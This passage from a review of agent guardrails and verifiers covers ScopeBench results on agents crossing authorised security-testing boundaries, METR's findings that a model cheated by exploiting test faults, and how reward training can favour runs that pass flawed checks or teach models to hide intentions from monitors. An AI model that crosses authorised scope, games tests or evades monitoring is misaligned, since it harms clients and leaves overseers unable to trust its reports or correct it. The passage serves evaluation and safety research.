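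The quality of the check seems to matter more. Agent-C and AgentSpec test exact conditions, while DynaGuard and the verifier in the tax study rely on a small model's reading of text. DynaGuard doubled conformance in retail but cut safe success by more than half. A vague or mistaken rejection can stop an agent that did nothing wrong, or fail to indicate what it should change. An exact rule can also detect invented identifiers by requiring each identifier to match the result of an earlier lookup. Sah and colleagues recommend such a check but didn't test one.

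The studies also count violations differently. With no guardrail, Qwen3-8B completed 11.3% of retail tasks and 12.0% of airline tasks within the rules, while the two models in the tax study completed between 0% and 2.6%. Qwen3-8B is the smallest of the three, so a difference in ability probably doesn't explain the gap. The tax study's stricter audit may explain much of it. A much smaller model also played the tax study's simulated customers, which could have made the conversations harder to follow.

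This difference in counting matters to the dispute because the tax study's separate audit could find violations that the verifier had missed, while Agent-C's conformance score covers only the rules that Agent-C enforces. A violation of any other rule shows up only if it changes the final database. For confirmations, the researchers added a tool that records the customer's approval. The solver can check that this record comes before the cancellation, but the record doesn't prove that the customer agreed.

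### Boundaries stated only in the instructions

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents respect a boundary when nothing stops them from crossing it. The benchmark has 30 web security testing tasks, in which a client authorises an agent to probe some systems and forbids it from probing others. In every task, the agent is asked to find a secret code that it can reach only by crossing the boundary. The right response is to stop and report that it can't reach the code within the authorised scope.

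Eight models attempted each task three times without a boundary, to measure ability, and six times with one. A program checked whether the agent submitted the code. In runs with a boundary, submitting it proves a violation. A model judge read the complete record of each remaining run.

| Model | Found the code, no boundary | Stayed within the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% |
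| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 60.6% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 86.7% |

Across all eight models, agents crossed the boundary in 558 of 1,440 runs, or 39%. The program detected only 227 of these, and the judge found the rest. In a sample of 100 runs that an expert labelled without seeing the judge's verdicts, the judge caught all 36 violations but also raised 14 false alarms. Correcting for the false alarms raises the range of adherence from 34.4–86.7% to 38.1–95.6%.

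A more capable model can be more obedient, as the first two rows show. Trinity's high score is harder to interpret, because an agent that rarely finds a way across a boundary has fewer chances to cross it. Writing the boundary as a formal document instead of a short message made almost no difference on average.

Caldwell and colleagues call the benchmark a pilot and treat its violation rates as an upper bound, because most real tasks can be finished without breaking the rules. But an airline agent gets a request it can't fulfill without breaking the rules whenever a passenger wants a refund that the policy forbids. Stating the rule in the agent's instructions evidently doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

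### One set of runs, three scores

Evaluation results for agents under pressure also depend heavily on how the evaluator treats violations. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon of ten hours means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids.

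| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same runs. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for someone who needs the work done as specified but may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, and counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

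All three estimates also depend on detecting cheating, because a cheating run that nobody notices counts as a success. How often a model cheats may also depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### When the verdict becomes the reward

In training, a false acceptance earns the same reward as good work. A simple model shows the effect. Let π₀(r) be the probability of run r before training and R(r) its reward, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Developers often maximise the reward while penalising large changes from the original agent. The best solution to that problem is

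π(r) = π₀(r) × e^(R(r)/β) / Z,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every passing run becomes more likely by the same factor, whether or not it is acceptable. On the invented hard task from earlier, suppose that a pass multiplies a run's weight by 20:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable and passes | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| Unacceptable and passes | 38.0% | 83.3% |
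| Fails | 57.3% | 6.3% |

The pass rate rises from 43% to 94%, but false acceptances more than double. The share of passing runs that are acceptable stays at 11%, the same ceiling as for resampling. Real training can do better or worse. If one violation passes on many tasks, the agent may learn it faster than it learns to do each task properly.

The chess experiment by Kim and colleagues gives some support to both sides. Rewarding only the right move made the written analysis worse. Rewarding true claims as well repaired it, but this was possible only because a chess engine could check the claims.

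An imperfect verifier can still be useful in training. Gandhi and colleagues trained an agent on a model judge's rubric scores, and the agent also did much better on AppWorld's own tests, which would be unlikely if it had learned mainly to get high scores from the judge.

None of these experiments trained an agent with a verifier that had a known gap and counted how often the agent came to rely on that gap. Abrich found that AppWorld's tests accept duplicate payment requests, a gap that would suit such an experiment, but did not train a model. A direct test would train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, one with the faulty verifier and one with the repaired version, and then use the repaired verifier to check both on new tasks.

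If developers add every check to the reward, they have no independent way to tell whether the agent has improved or has only learned to pass the checks. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's reasoning trace, since such training could encourage the model to conceal its intentions. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would detect something worse. METR says it might become more concerned if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. To find out, an outside evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, because testing the finished model isn't enough.

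### What would settle the dispute

Researchers should first replicate the tax study with frontier models, because GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B completed less than 30% of the tasks even when violations were ignored. They could test each model separately with a text-reading verifier, an exact verifier that only blocks, and Agent-C, then apply one separate audit to all the runs. That would distinguish the effect of the check's quality from the effect of offering a replacement.

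Such a study needs many runs. By the earlier formula for comparing two versions of an agent, confirming GPT-5's retail gain from 71.0% to 73.6% would take about 5,000 runs of each version if all runs were independent. Kamath and colleagues had 345. Comparing the versions task by task would reduce the number needed, but a gain this small is still uncertain.

Researchers should also report the safe success rate with and without the verifier, alongside the blocking rate. Readers who saw only the 94% blocking rate in the tax study would think the verifier had made the agents safe. If they saw the safe success rate only with the verifier, they might blame the blocking for that rate.

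The most informative test would use held-out conditions, which the evaluator knows but neither the agent nor the verifier has been given. A reasonable person should expect these conditions to hold, such as leaving a passenger's return flight unchanged. The evaluator would compare how often the agent breaks them with and without enforcement of the written rules. If enforcement makes these breaches more common, the sceptics are right that blocking an agent can push it into other violations within a run. If the breach rate stays the same or falls while the agent completes more tasks safely, the written checks are helping. Comparing breach rates before and after training would show whether rewarding the agent for passing the verifier had changed its behaviour on conditions that nobody checked. Once developers add a held-out condition to the rules or the reward, they need a new one for the next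 test.
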